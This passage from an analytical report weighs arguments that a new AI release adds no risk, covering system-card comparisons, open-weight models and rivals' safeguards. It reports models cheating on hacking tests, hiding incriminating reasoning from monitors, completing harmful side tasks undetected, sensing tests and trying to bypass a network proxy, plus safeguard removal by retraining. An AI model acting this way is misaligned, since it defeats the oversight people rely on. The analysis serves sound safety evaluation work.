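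Haiku 5.5 was also easier to hijack overall than the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 (7.1% against 1.0%). Comparing only their capabilities would have wrongly suggested that Haiku 5.5 was the safer of the two for this risk.

New kinds of input raise a similar problem, because a model that refuses a written request may not refuse the same request when part of it is in a picture. OpenAI tests for this with forbidden requests that combine text and images. It also added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The model was weeks old and already documented, but an always-on agent has more opportunities to go wrong than one that answers only when asked.

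Businesses that build on a hosted model usually write its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's message. Some services also let them train the model further or write the opening words of its replies. If a new model follows harmful instructions from these sources more readily than the old one, it poses more risk even at equal capability. Tests of Claude Sonnet 5 found it slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to harmful system prompts and to replies that someone else had begun, and slightly more willing to deceive users when a system prompt told it to, although Anthropic reported that all three rates remained low.

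### Changed tendencies

A model can also become more likely to lie, cheat or ignore restrictions without becoming more capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task or against its rules. Every model examined tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tests, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concluded that a model's training, including its alignment training, strongly influences this behaviour.

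The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the individual rates. Over 475 runs per model, AISI measured cheating rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. With that many runs, chance alone could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models. A developer therefore can't infer that a new model is no more inclined to cheat than an earlier one because it is no more capable, and has to measure its cheating rate.

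Differences in misbehaviour are harder to measure if the new model also hides its behaviour better. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Half as many flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaved half as often, or that it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught half as much of it. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, and its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade.

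### How Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5

Claude Sonnet 5 is the best-documented recent case of a developer relying on stronger models to release a weaker one. Anthropic published the system card on 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it used a different reference model in almost every domain. Its judgements were:

| Domain | Reference model | Anthropic's judgement of Sonnet 5 | Who could use the reference on 30 June |
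|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Sonnet 4.6 | More capable than a model already treated as above the threshold, so it gets the same kind of protections | General public |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.8 | Comparable, and below the threshold | General public |
| Automated AI research | Mythos 5 | Less capable on every automated test, and below the threshold | A set of US organisations |
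| Cyberattacks | Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Less capable, with similar safeguards | General public |
| Misaligned behaviour | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | No significant increase in a very low risk | Selected partners for Mythos Preview, general public for Opus 4.8 |

The June order had covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but never Sonnet 4.6 or the Opus models. Some US organisations had had access to Mythos 5 again for only a few days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

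Mythos 5's limited availability does not weaken the judgement on AI research. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 could not replace its own researchers, and a weaker model can't either, however many people use it. But Anthropic could not have justified Sonnet 5's cyber risk by pointing to Mythos 5's, which was acceptable partly because so few people could use that model.

For cyberattacks, Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8, a suitable reference because it is generally available and has similar safeguards. Sonnet 5 scored lower on most of the tests. For instance, it never produced a complete exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. But in a test on about 830 entry points into open-source software, Sonnet 5 scored 0.8 on two targets, while Opus 4.8 never scored above 0.6. A score of 1.0 means taking control of the program.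 The two higher scores may be luck, but a strict rule of "no more capable on any test" would have required an explanation.

Anthropic's classifiers block clearly malicious requests to Sonnet 5 and high-risk tasks that defenders sometimes need, such as writing exploits, but by default they don't block searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic sets the strictness of these safeguards by how much a model adds to what people can already get from widely used models and tools, so the safeguards themselves rest to a small extent on a no-added-risk argument. With the classifiers on, Sonnet 5 scored zero on three of the four cyber tests. Those runs show that the classifiers stop ordinary requests, but not how well they work against people trying to get around them, such as the Amazon researchers.

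The biology comparison was close. Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 on a test of practical virology, against 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and an average of 0.22 for human experts. It beat both Opus models in most conditions of a test on predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. Since Opus 4.8 wasn't clearly stronger, the safety argument depends on the claim that the two are "comparable", and Anthropic didn't specify how large a difference would still count as comparable.

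### Why a better-behaved model got a higher risk rating

Anthropic's summary rates Sonnet 5's alignment risk, the risk of harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. However, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, including unprompted deception of users and reckless tool use.

The fuller section of the system card words the rating differently. There, Anthropic rates the risk from its models as a whole as very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April. Sonnet 5 thus gets a rating Anthropic had already set for its newer models, and Anthropic argues that releasing Sonnet 5 does not raise the rating significantly.

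Anthropic argues that Sonnet 5 is significantly less capable than other generally available models and that its tendencies are not significantly more concerning, which are the two premises an inherited-safety argument requires. The capability premise is well supported in one respect, because Sonnet 5 almost never managed to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. It is weaker as a claim about generally available models, because Fable 5 was still off the market that day and Anthropic itself called Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 in biology.

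The premise about tendencies is the weaker one. Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor but was less well aligned than the recent Opus and Mythos models, whose rating it takes on. Anthropic was therefore relying on Sonnet 5's lower ability to make up for its worse tendencies, and a model priced for everyday work may also be used far more. Its lower ability may well be enough, but that is a judgement and doesn't follow from the comparison.

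Two other findings limit the evidence. In 6% of runs of Anthropic's most realistic test, Sonnet 5 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal activity mostly distinguished tests from real use. In rare cases during internal use, it also tried to get round a network proxy that blocked websites. Anthropic did not consider occasional actions of this kind a significant risk, but noted that it had little internal use to learn from.

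In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, after incidents during cybersecurity testing made it less certain. When it later released Haiku 5.5, it wrote that "a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk" and tested for it directly. On one test, with reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 completed a harmful side task undetected 6% of the time, against 49% for Opus 5.5. This was partly because Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, so the low rate reflects its tendencies as well as its limited ability.

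### Smaller models from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI applied strong protections to its cheaper models too. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) presented Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna as cheaper still. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated both, along with the flagship Sol, as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and described safeguards adapted to each model's abilities. This avoids the mistake of assuming that a smaller model is below a threshold because the larger one gets more attention.

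Gemini 3.7 Flash, the reference model for Gemini 3.8 Flash, was below all of Google's capability levels. But for cyberattacks and for help with weapons, it had already reached the alert thresholds, which Google sets below those levels as a warning. That left little room for a small gain to go unnoticed. Apart from capability, Google DeepMind found that the new model did 5.4 percentage points worse on an automated test of content safety in several languages, though reviewers who read the flagged answers judged most of them false alarms or not egregious. A test in English alone would have suggested a slight improvement.

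### Models used together

Comparing models one at a time can miss what an attacker could do with several together. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can misuse models in combination even if each model is safe on its own. An attacker can divide the work so that each model does a part it is able and willing to do.

In the worked example from the previous section, the reference model solved 100 of the 200 hacking exercises, and the new model solved 22 that the reference failed. An attacker with both models could solve 122, or 61%, which is 11 percentage points more than with the reference alone. Some of that gain would come from having a second try, so the fair comparison is with two attempts by the reference model.

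Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5 come close to measuring how well a weaker model can build on a stronger one's work. In an RNA design task, Anthropic gave each model eight scored reports of earlier attempts by the stronger Mythos Preview and asked it to improve on them. Sonnet 5 did better on every measure than it had without them, and roughly matched Opus 4.8 under the same conditions. The models also had 24 hours of computing time instead of two, and twice as many tokens, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reports alone. Still, a weaker model that can build on a stronger one's work may be more dangerous than its score without that help suggests.

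A new model adds nothing to any combination of models if the reference model is at least as good at every step and at least as willing to help with it, because an attacker could always use the reference instead. Willingness matters because a weak model with poor safeguards may do the one step that a strong model refuses. Nobody can test a new model alongside every other model, so a sensible minimum is to pair it with the strongest hosted model the public can use and with the best open-weight model.

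### Harms that grow with ordinary use

A chatbot can harm users who have no bad intentions. It might encourage a delusion, deepen somebody's dependence on it, or respond badly to a person thinking about suicide. Capability tests would not have caught the sycophancy that led OpenAI to roll back an update to GPT-4o in 2025, when the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

The argument that people can get the same thing elsewhere is weak here. A criminal who is refused one model goes looking for another. Somebody who opens a chatbot for help with homework and ends up depending on it wasn't looking for harm, and might never have met it if the chatbot had not been in an app they already used. Let *r* be the rate of harm per user. Then the harm that a release adds is

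new users × *r*(new) + switchers × (*r*(new) − *r*(old))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old and new models each seriously harm one user in 100,000 a year. If the new model draws 30 million people from the old one and 20 million who had never used a chatbot, its release adds 200 cases a year, all among the new users. If the new model is 10% more harmful, the release adds 250 cases, 220 among new users and 30 among people who switched. The existence of equally harmful rivals can cancel the cases among new users, who might have used a rival instead, but not the extra cases among people who switched.

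Low rates are therefore not reassuring for a product with a large audience. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described emotional dependency as highly important although it appeared to be rare. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, so a rate of one in 100,000 would mean thousands of people.

How safely a model responds also depends on where people use it. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm. On its own chat service, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Sonnet 5 responded appropriately in 90% of them, up from 82% for Sonnet 4.6. Without a system prompt, which is how other companies receive the model, it did so in 63%, down from 74%. Anthropic reported that this drop was not statistically significant, but if the published error ranges are 95% intervals, the data are consistent with a drop of up to about 22 points, so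 the result doesn't show that the new model is as safe. Unsafe replies to single messages that suggested a risk also rose without a system prompt, from 0.35% to 1.2%. Anthropic encourages companies that build on its models to add similar safety instructions, and the favorable comparison with Sonnet 4.6 holds only for those that do.

### What to request

| Difference | Evidence to request | What would defeat the argument |
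|---|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards | Attack tests on both models with safeguards on, by testers who try to get round them | The new model's safeguards fail more often, even by a few points |
| Downloadable weights | Tests after further training that removes refusals | The reference was acceptable because of safeguards or because the developer could withdraw it |
| Lower price or higher speed | A comparison with equal spending and equal time | The same budget buys clearly more successful attacks |
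| More users | Expected users, including how many are new to such models | Harm per user multiplied by new users exceeds what the developer calls acceptable |
| New tools or input types | Tests with every tool and input the product will offer | The developer tested only a version without them |
| Easier customisation | Tests with hostile system prompts and after customer training | Customers can switch off protections that the reference kept |
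| Changed tendencies | Rates of deception, cheating and rule-breaking for both models, with a check on how much the monitor misses | A higher rate, or a lower one that better concealment could explain |
| Combination with other models | Tests paired with the strongest public and open-weight models | The pair does something that neither the reference nor two attempts by it can do |

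## Arguing that an open-weight release adds little risk

In 2025 OpenAI could roll back the update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, but it could not take back the weights of gpt-oss after releasing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues draw this contrast in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). They report that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

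Publishing the weights also lets others remove the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open text models to ignore their safeguards. They think that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only increase the resources needed to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, sorts potential misusers by skill, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools up to groups with a developer's resources. Making safeguards harder to remove protects less than it seems to, because once one skilled team has removed them and uploaded the result, ordinary users can use that version without any skill.

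If a hosted model's safeguards let through 5% of misuse attempts, an open model with its safeguards removed lets through all of them. If attackers used both equally often, the open model would do no more damage only if its attempts succeeded at most one-twentieth as often as those that get past the hosted model's safeguards. Under the framework, an open-weight model should likewise count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, though the framework doesn't quantify the difference.

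That leaves an open-weight developer with few arguments. It can try to show that the model couldn't do serious harm even after an attacker had trained it further, which is an inability argument under the harshest conditions. It can argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. Or it can argue that the release adds no risk because people can already download comparable models. The inability argument gets harder to make with each generation, as models improve at biology and hacking, but the no-added-risk argument doesn't, because the models used for comparison are improving too.

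### Kapoor and Bommasani's six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave this kind of argument its standard form. They defined the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which the models increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. Their framework has six steps:

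1. **Identify the threat.** Name the kind of misuse, who would do it and how.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Find out what already stops it.
4. **Gather evidence of marginal risk.** Show what an open model lets the attacker do that closed models and older tools don't.
5. **Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defences may adapt at little cost, or not at all.
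6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

They applied this to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that in most cases the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. The studies also covered different steps, which in their view explains why the debate had been so heated. For example, one person may show that a model writes convincing scam emails, and another may answer that email providers already filter scams. The first claim is about the model and the second is about existing defences, so both can be true.

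Weak evidence of marginal risk does not show that the risk is low, and Kapoor and colleagues asked for better studies rather than declaring open models safe. They did judge the marginal risk low in some cases, such as automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where earlier technology had already shown how attackers and defenders adapt. They made that judgement in February 2024, and it looks dated now that Epoch AI has got browser exploits from GLM-5.3. They themselves wrote that the risk would change as models and defences changed. The harm from open-weight image models is already clear. According to Casper and colleagues, altered versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

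Kapoor and colleagues compared open models as a group with closed models and older technology, but developers deciding on a release now usually compare their own open model with other open models. Every release can pass that comparison even if open models as a group add a great deal of risk, because the baseline already includes the risk from the other open models.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

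Before gpt-oss, developers of open models mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of safety for a model that anyone can retrain, so Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. OpenAI never published these versions.

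Their four main reference models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking and o3. The first three were Chinese models, among the strongest open-weight models of the time. The fourth was a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. They also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, which reportedly ran on DeepSeek R1, to see what an open model could do with a web browser.

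The biology results for the maliciously trained gpt-oss were:

| Test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Hands-on know-how that textbooks leave out | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Behind | Within the noise of all three |
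| TroubleshootingBench | Reasons why an experiment failed | Behind | Significantly ahead |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Virology, molecular biology and work with pathogens | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

On spotting mistakes in protocols, gpt-oss still fell short of human experts after the extra training.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, because it considered even its most capable released models well below its High threshold. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Extra training raised the score on professional-level hacking exercises slightly, by less than the margin of error. In simulated company networks, all the models scored zero unless the testers gave them hints. OpenAI also estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three quarters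 of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching downloaded code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

The comparison with o3 supports the inherited-safety form of the argument, since OpenAI had assessed o3 against a threshold, and the comparison with the Chinese models supports the no-added-risk form. OpenAI made the second comparison fairly demanding by testing existing open models unmodified against gpt-oss after the malicious training. OpenAI reports in the model card that on most evaluations at least one of them nearly matched gpt-oss.

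The result on TroubleshootingBench counts against this argument, because gpt-oss beat the other open models significantly even before the malicious training. Scientists with PhDs wrote the questions from protocols that they had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, so no model could have memorised the answers. OpenAI built the test, and it may happen to suit OpenAI's model. But a test with new questions is usually better evidence than one whose questions have been public for a year, and gpt-oss would have failed a strict rule of "no more capable on any test".

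OpenAI wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, so it did not claim to meet such a rule. An argument that a model adds *little* risk needs a margin, and the study gives no number for how large an advance would have been significant.

### The training that the rivals did not get

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to bring out its worst-case capabilities but tested the other open models more or less as their makers had released them. Wallace and colleagues admit that this underestimates what the other models could do in the worst case, and explain that they lacked the resources to train every comparison model the same way.

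The direction of the error is easy to work out. Let *G* be the most that an attacker could get out of gpt-oss with further training, and *R* the most that the attacker could get out of the best rival. The added capability is *G − R*. OpenAI measured *g − r*, where *g* is the score of gpt-oss after OpenAI's own training and *r* is the rival's score without any. So

measured gap = (*G − R*) + (*R − r*) − (*G − g*)

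*R − r* is the rival's untapped ability, and it makes gpt-oss's lead look larger than it is. *G − g* is the ability OpenAI failed to bring out of gpt-oss, and it makes the lead look smaller. OpenAI used its best training methods on gpt-oss and none of them on the rivals, so *R − r* is probably the larger of the two. The measured gap therefore probably overstates the added risk, which is the safer error for a developer arguing for release.

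This is not guaranteed, though. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why *G − g* isn't zero: their training data were small and patchy, their tools were simple, and an attacker might restore some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Attackers also have years to work on a published model, while OpenAI had only until launch.

The study also treats test scores as the only difference between models, though it notes that ease of running or retraining a model could matter too. It probably does here. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single graphics card with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. If gpt-oss is only as good as they are but many more people can run it at home, *N* goes up even though *c* doesn't.

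METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether an attacker could train gpt-oss up to the High threshold. METR did not attempt a full assessment of the model's abilities or give an opinion on whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI's model card lists which of the outside reviewers' recommendations the company followed and which it didn't. Other developers would do well to copy this practice.

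Judged by the six steps, the gpt-oss study is strong on evidence of marginal risk and on stating uncertainties. It clearly identifies two threats, novices making known biological weapons and skilled hackers automating their work. It gives much less detail on how often such attacks happen now or how well existing defences would cope, and its discussion of defending against new risks is mostly a call for more investment. Wallace and colleagues didn't intend the study to settle the release decision alone. They also warned developers to consider absolute risk, because small advances by successive open models can add up.

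### What people can download since gpt-oss

The set of models available for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the outside biology tests did not include them.

Since then the open models have improved a lot. In July 2026 Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) listed scores for several open-weight models on benchmarks that OpenAI had also used for gpt-oss:

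| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Best open model listed, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 80.1% | 91.1% (Kimi K2.6) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 62.4% | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 14.9% | 40.1% (GLM-5.2) |

These differences are large enough to matter even though the two companies ran the tests separately. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 have come out since. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares them on 69 difficult tasks that involve making code run faster on graphics chips. GLM-5.2 solved 42 on average, Mistral Large 4 about 50, GLM-5.3 about 53 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 61. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra solved 63.

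These benchmarks don't measure dangerous ability directly, but they show how much downloadable models have improved since August 2025. The argument that "people can already download something as good" can therefore be used to defend releasing more capable models now than it could then.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was focused on letting customers adapt the model rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. It also reported that the last phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5.

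Inkling was a good candidate for the no-added-risk form of the argument. Its model card compares it with five other open-weight models, and on each of the eighteen ability benchmarks where the card gives a score for any of them, at least one beat Inkling. The gap was often wide. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. OpenAI could not make a similar claim for gpt-oss, whose maliciously trained version was generally the most capable open model in the biology tests.

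Thinking Machines asked whether releasing Inkling's weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models pose. In its July assessment, it wrote that a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous-capability frontier is "important but not sufficient", so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use. These factors are part of what the gpt-oss study left out by counting only test scores.

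The company's internal tests had three parts. The first measured knowledge of weapons and hacking and the ability to use it. The second consisted of a broad set of direct requests for harmful content. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. The company found Inkling and its smaller version in line with other open-weight models on all three.

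Four outside organisations, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research, also tested Inkling before release. The other two were Scale AI, which looked for ways to make the model break the company's rules, and Handshake AI, which examined how it treats vulnerable people, including in conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

The third part was a fine-tuning study meant to find the worst that Inkling could do, and the company also tested versions with refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines concluded from all this that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The model card doesn't give a number for "material" either.

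The comparison with other open models is weakest for audio input, Inkling's most unusual ability. None of the other open models has a score on the three audio benchmarks in the card. The company's own tests with harmful audio prompts help, but it is hard to show that people can already get this ability from a downloadable model when few such models have it.

The model's size is only a limited barrier to misuse, because outside companies host the model and sell access to it. Very few people could run it at home, since it has 975 billion parameters and needs at least 2 TB of graphics memory, or 600 GB in a compressed version. But a criminal can pay a hosting company for access instead. Those companies can at least watch for misuse and ban accounts, which nobody can do for a copy on a private cluster.

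Thinking Machines changed the order of release for its next model, Inkling 2 Small. In November it offered the model through its own customisation service, Tinker, with the weights closed, and planned to publish them the following week, once outside testing was complete. The model again looked like a follower: on each of six coding and research benchmarks, a model from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, three Chinese companies that publish weights, scored higher. The hosted stage lets the company withdraw the model if the testers find a problem, but a week without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*T* rule, it leaves an upper bound of about 13 catastrophes a month, so the case for publishing the weights depends on what the testers find.

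### The November 2026 framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* turns practice like this into a general procedure. One of its two authors, Z.ai, makes GLM-5.3 and has an interest in rules that let it keep publishing weights, but much of the framework is stricter than what developers usually do.

It judges a release on four things: where and how people will run the model, who might misuse it, what the model lets people do after a well-resourced group has trained it further, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release is too dangerous when the first three together could cause more harm than society can withstand. So the same model could be acceptable one year and unacceptable another, depending on how many systems defenders have fixed.

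The result puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, but only if the risk is also broadly acceptable for versions with their safeguards removed and versions trained maliciously. In the yellow zone, it should release in stages or give access only to vetted researchers or approved users, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its release, the framework can only recommend responses by the rest of society, since nobody can retract the weights.

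The framework also requires testing under malicious training before release, partly because the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards tends to widen as models get larger. Comparing two large models with their refusals intact could therefore miss more than comparing two small ones.

Its treatment of the baseline is less convincing. The framework accepts that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". But it bases the amount of testing on how the model compares with the closed frontier, and models well below that frontier get the least. Criminals can't easily use a closed model's abilities if its safeguards work. A new model could therefore trail the closed frontier by half a year, get lighter testing, and still be far better than anything criminals can already download. GLM-5.3 was roughly in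 that position for cyberattacks in August.

### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is that downloads can't be recalled. The usual reply is that the reference model can't be recalled either, so a new model that is no better changes nothing. That is correct if the comparison is correct, but if the comparison is wrong, the harm can last longer because the developer can't withdraw the model. Let *q* be the chance that the developer has wrongly judged the new model to be no more dangerous, and *h* the extra harm per month if so. A hosted developer that would notice within three months and withdraw the model faces an expected extra harm of 3*qh*. An open-weight developer has to wait until somebody else publishes a stronger open model or defenders catch up. If that takes a year, the expected extra harm is 12*qh*, four times as much for the same quality of testing. An open-weight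 developer should therefore use a smaller non-inferiority margin and larger tests than a hosted one.

A second problem is that the no-added-risk form fails as stated when the new model is even slightly better than every open rival. If attackers use the best model available, releasing it raises *c\**, the capability they can reach. Developers answer that a few points on a benchmark are within the noise or too little to matter, and for gpt-oss that may well have been true. But that answer works only if the developer set an acceptable margin beforehand.

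A new model can also add risk by being more popular than an equally capable one, because a well-known company's model reaches attackers who had never heard of the other. A company's reputation for caution adds to this effect, since people trust its model more and build better tools for it. Organisations that avoid Chinese models may adopt an American one, and some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models in American companies. Most of the additional users are harmless, but some are attackers, who also benefit from the better tools.

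A popular model can also reduce harm if it has good refusals and draws ordinary users away from a model with poor ones, because fewer of them will receive dangerous help by default. On FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, Inkling scored 78.0% on adversarial prompts, the highest of the open models in its model card, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. Attackers can strip the refusals from both models, but the difference matters for people who don't try to. A developer could therefore honestly argue that its release lowers some risks and raises others, provided that it says so if it subtracts one from the other.

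Supporters of open weights often reply that defenders benefit too. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it and keep confidential code private, and small organisations without access to a restricted closed model can still use an open one. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests that some skills, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, help defenders more, while others, such as exploitation and evasion, help attackers more. It offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits to study questions such as whether further training can improve the defensive skills without much improving the offensive ones, which is still a hypothesis.

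The reply that an open release helps defenders is hard to combine with the argument that it adds no risk. If attackers gain nothing from a new model because they can already download one as good, defenders gain little from it too. Defenders may still get a better licence, a lower price or a supplier they trust, but not a new ability to find flaws. A developer that claims a large benefit for defenders concedes that the model does something new, and then has to weigh that benefit against the new risk, as Z.ai tried to do for GLM-5.3.

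The other common reply is that withholding a model changes little because attackers will get an open model anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums it up as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies took this side in an open letter. Anthropic did not sign, and wrote in its own statement that it had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

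The effect of withholding an open-weight model depends on how soon an equivalent would appear. For gpt-oss the wait was probably weeks, since two strong rivals came out while OpenAI was still testing. For Inkling there was no wait, because several open models were already ahead of it on the day of its release. For the first open model with a dangerous capability, the wait might be months, which would give defenders time to fix many systems. Astral Codex Ten reported that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that the letter hardly addressed this. Companies on both sides agree about harmless open models but disagree about the first dangerous one, and the argument that a release adds no risk can't justify releasing it.

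### When the model is ahead of its open rivals

A developer that finds its model clearly ahead in a dangerous domain can't use the no-added-risk argument, but it can still offer access without publishing the weights. Thinking Machines proposes that a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, starting perhaps with monitored hosted access, then hosted customisation, then access for vetted defenders. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become publishable once defenders have used it to fix their systems. A much worse reason to publish it would be that a rival has released something stronger.

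The developer can also filter the training data to try to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls this one of the most durable defences available, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. It cites studies in which filtered models resisted malicious training much better than models with safeguards added afterwards. If the filtering works, the developer could argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability (an inability argument) instead of comparing it with a released model.

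The results for gpt-oss are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. With refusals removed, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. Casper and colleagues note that other teams have had much more success, and suspect that the details of the filtering matter. They think it works better when developers remove whole fields of science than when they remove narrow topics. Filtering also can't stop a model from using a dangerous fact that somebody supplies in a document or web page. In hacking, attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge, and nobody has yet shown that filtering can remove a model's offensive ability without also removing its defensive ability.

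## Lowering safeguards because a rival's are weaker

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also use the no-added-risk argument to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose its model could help people make biological weapons, so the company screens every conversation with strict classifiers. A rival then releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The company may reason that attackers will now use the rival's model, so its own classifiers cost money and annoy customers without making anyone safer. The company concedes that its model is dangerous and argues only that its safeguards no longer reduce the risk.

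When Williams and colleagues reviewed company policies in October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, and at least six of them referred to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did this mainly to define which models counted as dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let a rival's model influence how well they protected a model they already considered dangerous.

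### What the policies allowed in 2025

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024 and kept the broader wording in May 2025. The exception now covered any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

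In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but with more conditions. If a rival released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce the safeguards it required for its own models, provided that it:

- rigorously confirmed that this had happened;
- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
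- publicly acknowledged the change;
- kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shared information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism almost at once, as Fortune (2025) reported.

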